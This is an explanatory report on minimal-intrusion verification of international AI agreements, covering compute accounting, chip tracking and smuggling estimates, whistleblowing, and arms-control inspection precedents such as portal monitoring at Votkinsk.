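# Minimal-intrusion verification and inspection of AI systems

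## What has to be checked, and what makes a check intrusive

In both arms control and regulation, verification means checking whether a party keeps a rule it has accepted. For artificial intelligence, the rule might cap the size of a model, require safety tests before release, or halt some kinds of development. Checking is difficult because the evidence is largely material that companies and governments guard closely: the models, the methods behind them, and their users' data. Researchers working on minimal-intrusion verification look for checks that catch violations with as little disclosure, cost and disruption as possible. Most of the methods are designs or early pilots.

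The prover is the party that must show it is following the rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. A prover may be a company, or a state that answers for the companies on its territory. A verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, an international body or a rival government. Nuclear arms control has used both international bodies and rival governments as verifiers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks many states as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

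### Training, inference and the machines that do them

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model text or tasks, measures how far its output is from what the developer wanted, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer but doesn't change them.

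Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many accelerators can do either job, which makes verification considerably harder. Companies wire thousands of accelerators together into clusters, which they house in data centres, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

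The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetical operations it takes. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

If an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 operations, this cluster would reach the cap in 29 days. A verifier who knows only the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran can therefore calculate the most training the prover could have done, without seeing the model.

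Nearly every proposal also uses hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint; the widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. Changing one comma in a novel completely changes its fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's fingerprint. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of its training data today and keep the data itself. If an inspector asks to see the data next year, the developer cannot substitute a cleaner set, because the fingerprints would not match. A hash that a prover hands over in advance for this purpose is called a commitment.

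### Claims an agreement might need checked

The claims that a verifier might have to confirm include these:

- A training run stayed under an agreed size.
- These accelerators only serve users and train nothing.
- The model now answering users is the same one that passed the safety tests.
- The prover has no large cluster that it has not reported.

The second and third resemble examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, a hardware firm that is building verification equipment. Amodo also includes a claim that training follows agreed code and data. Baker and colleagues consider a wider range of hypothetical rules, including public disclosure of every frontier model (one trained with computing power near the largest in use), sharing access to a country's best models with other countries, and limits on models specialised for military use. They argue that much of the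 work of checking these different rules is the same: finding out which models, data and code the prover actually used, then running the relevant test on them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models, because the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not good enough. A verifier can confirm that a model scored below some level on a test of dangerous knowledge, but this does not establish that the model is safe. A rule can also be badly chosen even if compliance is fully checkable, since a cap on computing operations only roughly limits harmful abilities.

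Much of the field builds its checks around computing power, or "compute". The UN board reasons that frontier models need a great deal of it, that the buildings that hold it are hard to hide, and that it can be counted, unlike data and ideas. The supply is also narrow, since a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues add that accounting for AI chips is less intrusive than accounting for electricity or algorithms. Electricity has countless uses besides AI, and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so tracking either would mean prying into far more of a society.

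Baker and colleagues limit verification to "large-scale" work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because below that line a verifier would have to inspect small clusters and eventually consumer hardware. But misusing a frontier model may not require the huge cluster needed to train it, and as chips and algorithms improve, a given level of ability takes less computing power and eventually falls below any fixed threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that no such threshold can work indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

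### The four subgoals

Verification in this scheme begins with the prover confidentially declaring which large clusters it owns and what it does with them. This splits computing work into declared compute, which the prover has reported, and undeclared compute, which it has not. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals, adapted from a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material.

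| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | A violation it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work is described accurately | The developer reports one training run but carried out a different one |
| 1B | Declared work has the required properties | An accurately reported model never passed a required safety test |
| 2A | Known data centres do nothing undeclared | Chips reported as serving users train a new model at night |
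| 2B | No hidden data centres exist | A cluster runs in a building that appears on no declaration |

If all four subgoals hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules on any large scale, because it has declared all its large-scale work and that work complies. Subgoal 1A deals with false declarations, but only a check under 1B would catch a prover that honestly lists training data containing forbidden biological sequences and hopes nobody reads the list closely. Subgoal 2B also covers unreported clusters inside buildings known to the verifier.

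Not every claim needs all four. To confirm that a deployed model is the tested one, a verifier needs 1A for the model's identity and 1B for the test result, and can ignore what the rest of the prover's chips are doing. The claim that certain chips only serve users depends mostly on 2A and partly on 1A. A claim that one training run stayed under the limit covers only that run, but a claim that the prover has trained nothing above the limit covers every chip it controls and needs all four. Claims about what somebody has not done require the most checking, and agreements to restrain development consist mainly of such claims.

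The subgoals also help identify where a scheme is weak. Suppose a verifier would catch cheating under 1A, 1B and 2A nine times in ten, but would find a hidden data centre only one time in five. A sensible cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the whole scheme would have roughly a 20 per cent chance of detecting the violation. Most verification proposals assume this kind of cheat, which cryptographers call a covert adversary: a party that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. In this example, adding instruments to the known data centres would make the scheme more intrusive with almost no gain in deterrence.

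This rule of thumb does not account for cost, and a secret data centre is a much more expensive way to cheat than a false log entry. It also does not account for a prover who cheats a little in several places, staying below the threshold in each. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for that case, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall threshold.

### Six kinds of intrusion

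Intrusion covers everything a check imposes on the prover: disclosure of secrets, expense, computing power taken out of use, delay or downtime, new security exposure, and outsiders on site. A method can be less intrusive than another in one respect and more intrusive in a different one, so calling it "less intrusive" is vague unless the respect is specified.

Developers usually worry most about an inspection exposing their secrets. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Anyone who copies that file has the finished model without having paid for the research, chips or electricity. Algorithms are even easier to carry away, since a better training method may take only a page to write down. A verifier who records a service's traffic also records what its customers type, including medical questions, contracts and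 unreleased software.

The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which disclosing even basic facts about a data centre, such as its location or capacity, may give away something of strategic value. Baker and colleagues worry less about this kind of disclosure than about revealing weights and algorithms. They concede that an adversary could in principle use a list of data centres as a list of targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

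Security exposure is what a thief could take because of the verifier's equipment, such as a recorder on a cable or inspection software with access to a chip's memory. It differs from disclosure, which is what the verifier learns when everything works as designed. Even if an agreement promises that a device will release only "pass" or "fail", the prover still has to ask who built the device and what else it could be made to do. The UN board thinks some checks can already use confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data encrypted and releases only agreed results, but doubts that it would hold against every state-level attacker.

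Money, computing power and time are easier to count. Some proposals would require a prover to replace chips whose security features are too weak, or to pay for a separate cluster that both sides trust. Setting aside 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip fleet for verification takes 1,000 chips away from training models and serving customers. Stopping a 10,000-chip cluster for one day wastes $480,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and the developer may mind the lost day more than the money if its rivals keep running. The owner of a live service can schedule a single interruption for a quiet hour, but an instrument that slows every reply affects every user all day.

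An inspector who visits a site to count accelerators also sees the cabling and cooling, and perhaps whose equipment the company buys. The host has to vet and escort visitors, and keep them away from whatever the agreement does not cover. Governments may also object on principle, since some will regard any such visit as interference in domestic affairs. Baker and colleagues also worry about the power of a verifier that can see into every large AI developer, because somebody could abuse the information it holds.

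### Too little and too much

A verifier would miss nothing if the prover handed over its weights, its logs and access to its building, but no serious developer would agree to that. Nobody would mind a monthly reading of the electricity meter, which would show that the cluster had been busy but not whether it had been serving users or training a forbidden model. The UN board similarly notes that more refined instruments, power meters and bandwidth monitors fitted to existing hardware, can measure energy use and patterns of communication but not the content of the computation.

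An agreement can fail if its checks reveal too little or too much. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, notes that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether the states involved can tell who is complying. States have little reason to restrain themselves if they cannot tell, but they will not admit inspectors if they expect the check to expose their secrets. According to Baker and colleagues, preventing leaks that endanger security has been politically crucial to past international verification, and preventing leaks of trade secrets has also mattered, though less.

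The verifier also has secrets to protect. A prover that knows the exact test questions can prepare a model to pass, so a scheme that lets the prover see everything may be easier to cheat.

Much of the technical work tries to ease this problem by separating what a machine examines from what a person learns. A sealed computer might process the prover's full records and release only a one-word result. If this works, it greatly reduces disclosure, but the check is still intrusive in other ways, because the computer costs money, takes time, and requires both sides to trust whoever built it.

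### Where matters stand in December 2026

So far, governments have mainly agreed to talk. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the first official one since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

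Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would also be exceptionally hard to verify, because it concerns how armed forces make decisions and not how many chips they run.

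The more specific request came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They added that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

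The signers did not say what "pacing" would consist of, so verifiers have no defined rule to check. In an August 2026 report, the think tank IFP calls the term vague and proposes a narrower version that would name the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks, set thresholds, and require developers to shift resources elsewhere once they cross one. It also recommends shared hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. Amodo is assembling a pilot on one rack of Nvidia accelerators, and the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded team tries to defeat. Experts disagree widely about how feasible the most ambitious hardware schemes are between rival states. Estimates collected by the UN board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

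No binding international agreement in force provides for the verification of AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it follows up on compliance through a conference of the parties and a duty to report. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

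## Checks that install nothing in the data centre

Some checks need neither a visit to a data centre nor a new device inside it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sorted ten methods by whose consent they require. A state can use five of them on its own: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Arms controllers call such methods national technical means. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the consent of the state under suspicion. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report forbidden uses, needs the cooperation of chipmakers.

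That last category has developed fastest since 2024. Nvidia now requires some customers to run software that checks where its accelerators are, so commercial location tracking has begun without a treaty. Researchers have also changed their minds about which methods matter most. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which might expose a violation on its own. They regard satellite images as only a supplement.

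### Buildings and power

Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across, which is enough to pick out cooling units, and infrared sensors can detect the heat that thousands of accelerators give off. Globaia's *The Build-out* maps data centres with coarser images from Europe's Copernicus satellites, which still show the halls, the electrical substation and the ground where the next building will go. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear sites, and treaties can forbid states to interfere with this kind of monitoring.

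The research group Epoch AI maps data centres by combining satellite images with construction permits and other public information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its notes on one site, where the turbines looked connected, with little construction around them. From this and earlier posts by Elon Musk, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia accelerators were running there. The images suggested that the site had power, but the number of chips seems to have depended on Musk's posts. In November 2025 the map covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI was still adding sites, so the other 85 per cent was not necessarily hidden.

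A state that wants to hide a data centre can build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. It can also spread the computing across many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that improving methods of distributed training let such sites work as one, so a verifier may have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips.

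Electricity records give a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, and each accelerator, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site can then run about 71,000 accelerators. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, the site could reach a cap of 10^25 operations in four days. This estimate depends heavily on the chip model, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A cheat can also place the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use is easier to hide.

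This method can also be intrusive. If a state refuses to share its grid data, a rival can obtain them only by espionage.

### Sales, customs and payments

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate. The verifier collects chipmakers' sales records, customs declarations and banks' reports of suspicious payments. It then subtracts the chips that a country has declared from the total that entered the country, and any left over need an explanation.

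US export controls have tested this approach in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that, by the end of 2025, they had smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

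Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. It discounted these for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up on the assumption that investigators had noticed between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each handled, and got about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

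Investigators can use customs records to decide where to look. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This mismatch does not identify any individual server. In another case, press reports alleged that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The import total came from paperwork, but someone had to catalogue the machines to find the gap.

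Smugglers use shell companies, and a state that makes its own chips can avoid customs records. Sellers can make smuggling harder by checking their buyers. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, shortened its list of approved customers, sent out field inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

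### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. The verifier's server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret stored inside it, and returns the signature. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

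Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid signature after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 kilometres, but a careful verifier uses the larger figure in case the other side has a faster link.

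A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a cheat cannot make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply does not show where the chip is, since a cheat can add delay. A chip that replies after 30 milliseconds could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes both Malaysia and much of China. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 kilometres to that range. The verifier therefore needs servers fairly close to where honest chips are supposed to be. The imprecision is an advantage for the prover. Scher and Thiergart note that the method may reveal only a chip's general location and that nobody has to enter the building.

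The measurement locates the private key, which may not be where the chip is. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign the random numbers while the accelerator works in Shenzhen. Forwarding each number to the real chip would not work, because the extra distance would add a measurable delay. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, and expect chips to need better tamper protection before rival states can rely on such checks.

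Nvidia's version began as optional software for customers to install, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company made the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators. The software combines signal delay with the servers' self-reported data and covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is on the order of 1 per cent of the world's stock. The software may well help Nvidia notice when a customer's chips disappear, but it would provide much weaker evidence if a government controlled the data centre,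 the servers and the people who install the software.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that shows whether someone has diverted them. The department could accept signal timing, periodic on-site audits or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements from the companies themselves. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, rightly notes that an owner who can predict the date of an audit can move the evidence first.

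The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this. It has publicly objected to a stronger measure, "kill switches" that would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could exploit them. The bill does not require kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) points out.

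The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). By 8 December the House had added the act to its annual defence bill, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

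Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting accelerators in Malaysia over the internet. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed such rentals, with some restrictions. Nvidia has since said it will implement new Commerce Department rules on remote access.

### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has estimated how much computing power China could hide from a determined verifier. The estimate is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader commenting on the project's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes the figures. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and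 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 per cent interval assumes that both governments act competently.

The range comes from modelling and judgement. The follow-up post calls it a current best guess and says that team members had different intuitions. Epoch AI's smuggling figures allow a rough comparison. Of the 660,000 H100-equivalents it counts as smuggled, perhaps 360,000, or about 1.6 per cent of the world's stock, had never appeared in a public allegation. That share is slightly above the top of the range, but export enforcement in those years was presumably weaker than Plan A would require, and US agencies may know about more chips than they have disclosed.

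Even a very small hidden share of computing power is enough to break a fixed cap. One-tenth of one per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was about 22,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40 per cent of capacity would pass 10^25 operations in 13 days. The AI Futures Project aims instead to stop a secret project from overtaking everyone else. It argues that algorithms leak to secret projects but computing power does not, so its plan lets declared computing power grow while holding back algorithmic progress. A secret project with 1 per cent of computing power would then be far behind. One reader asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms, which seems to me the hardest question for the plan.

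Outside estimates are also too imprecise to expose a hidden cluster by subtracting known chips from the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including chips it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 300 clusters of 10,000 each.

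### What insiders can report

Satellites, power records, customs data and location checks all find or count hardware, but they show little about what it computes. The people who run the hardware may well know, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to help check claims about models, development practices and chip production.

Whether anyone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how much they risk by speaking up. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 87 per cent for 200 people but only 18 per cent for 20. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report from the group of 200 also falls to 18 per cent. Real colleagues do not decide independently, and a government that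 picks loyal staff and watches them closely can lower everyone's chance at once. AI could also make a report less likely, since a project that leaves most of its research to AI agents needs fewer people to keep the secret.

Wasil and colleagues suggest legal protection, anonymous channels and rewards for whistleblowers. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. After three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million and the three received $83 million. But in that case a government was protecting people who accused a company. An engineer who accuses their own government of breaking a treaty needs protection from that government, and probably a way for their family to leave the country.

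A state can also stop its engineers from contacting the verifier. Regular in-person interviews get around this because the verifier comes to the staff and interviews everyone, so attending does not mark anyone out as an informer. Interviewers can compare answers to find contradictions. Baker and colleagues warn that the result depends on how well accomplices lie, and that better lie-detection technology might help but would be open to abuse. Whistleblowing can also leak trade secrets, so they propose narrow programmes in which staff report confidentially, and only on compliance with the agreed rules.

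Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages or break into networks without anyone's permission. This can be more intrusive than an inspection, because the target has no say in what the spies take. The findings are also hard to use. A government that learns about a secret training run from an agent inside a rival's laboratory may be unable to convince anyone else without exposing the agent.

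## On-site inspection, from missile factories to data centres

A government that wants better evidence than satellites and informers provide has to ask its rival to admit inspectors. Rivals usually refuse, sometimes even when they have little to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute these refusals to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war or an arms race, so the host keeps them out and both sides continue arming.

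### When a host can afford to let inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, a cheat has a probability λ of completing its weapon. If it does not, the watcher catches it with probability τ. The cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, S, in either case, because a finished weapon becomes known at once. Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future gains, the agreement deters cheating when

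(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k,

where G is what the weapon would gain the cheat and k is the cost of trying to build it.

Suppose S is 100, G is 500, k is 5 and λ is 10 per cent. The right-hand side is then 45, and the watcher needs a detection rate of at least 39 per cent. If the cheat were twice as likely to finish in each period, the required rate would jump to 94 per cent. (In the full model, S and G also change with λ.)

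The inequality sets a minimum level of openness for the host. There is also a maximum, because greater openness teaches the watcher more about the host's weaknesses, and at some point the watcher would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness carried no military risk, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

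One test of the theory is arms control between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They never agreed limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far the country's stocks of war material had fallen.

In Iraq, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and captured recordings show officials discussing whether inspection requests would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between inspection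 and the regime's security, which is a lot to attribute to a single cause.

AI fits both parts of the condition poorly. A large cluster can exceed a training cap within weeks, so a yearly inspection would come far too late. A thorough inspection would also reveal a great deal. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) lists what a monitor might learn while checking the size of a training run: how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Theft of the model weights would be worse, because the inspecting side would gain the capability that the agreement was meant to limit.

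Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how such agreements fare when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley uses their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big training cluster is nearly as visible as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine from outside as a fermenter's.

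*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology which improves monitoring can make agreement harder if it also improves espionage. Daley expects AI to make this problem worse, because a host will release less data if it fears what a rival's software could infer from it, now or in ten years. The rival then knows less and demands more access.

Deciding how much access is enough is also partly a political choice. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

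### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best-known case in which negotiators eased the conflict by changing the procedure. It banned a class of land-based missiles small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellite. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. The later proposal limited intrusive monitoring to one production site on each side.

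The Soviet Union chose its missile plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, records that the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Americans could tell the missiles apart by this 20-centimetre difference, so they never had to enter the plant.

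Up to 30 inspectors lived beside it, watched the gate day and night, and patrolled the fence. The procedure, called portal monitoring, worked like this:

1. Soviet staff declared any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the gate.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left, and waved the small ones through.
3. If a railcar held a missile, they measured the canister and X-rayed it to find the length and diameter of the second stage.
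4. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside.

The treaty also protected the host. Soviet escorts examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival, could impound anything unrelated to the treaty, and watched every measurement. At ordinary inspections of missile bases, only the escorts could operate the cameras, and each side kept a copy of every photograph.

Soviet inspectors did the same job at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles left each week. At first they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The United States built them a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and the treaty required the Soviet side to pay for it.

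The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the central check, took much longer to get working. Both sides had signed the treaty and accepted the machine in principle, but it did not come into regular use until late March 1990, 20 months after inspections began in July 1988. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety and data-storage procedures, and on 9 March they sent three missile railcars out without letting the Americans scan them. The US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both governments spent five days at the plant agreeing on changes.

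The Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, since they were watching only one factory. They had the right to stay there for 13 years. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew, citing Russian non-compliance (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

Portal monitoring suits objects that are too big to hide and have to leave by a gate. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly watch for racks of accelerators moving in or out. However, a trained model can leave over the network, so they would have to monitor that as well. No one has found a measurement as simple as those 20 centimetres for telling a forbidden model from a permitted one.

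### Shrouds, seals and cameras

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover ordinary chemical plants with trade secrets to protect. It lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and only the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

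The host can limit what the inspectors see, under rules known as managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps the rest of a sample's composition secret. It may ask inspectors to search only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

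Much of this would carry over to a data centre. The host could cover the cabling and let inspectors pick 20 racks out of 800 to open. Logging off the computers would work less well, because in a data centre they hold the evidence, whereas at a chemical plant they are mostly incidental to the inspection.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request one when the suspected state has a powerful ally. The requesting government has to make an open accusation, which may harm its diplomatic relations even if the accusation is correct.

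The IAEA relies more on routine. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An inspector measures the nuclear material in a container once, then applies a seal that shows whether someone has opened the container but does not prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the camera recorded nothing unusual, the inspector usually doesn't need to measure everything again, which spares the host a good deal of repeated inspection.

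Inspectors could seal server racks too. But accelerators fail, and replacing them at a large cluster would mean constantly breaking and renewing seals. Each repair would need a witness or a camera.

### Instruments that answer only yes or no

The conflict between verification and secrecy is especially clear with nuclear warheads. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, for example before its owner dismantles it. Measuring the radiation it gives off would confirm this but would also reveal how the weapon is built. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it in isolation and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

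American laboratories built two well-known examples, CIVET and TRIS, which Cankaya cites as precedents for AI in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware for one task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum.

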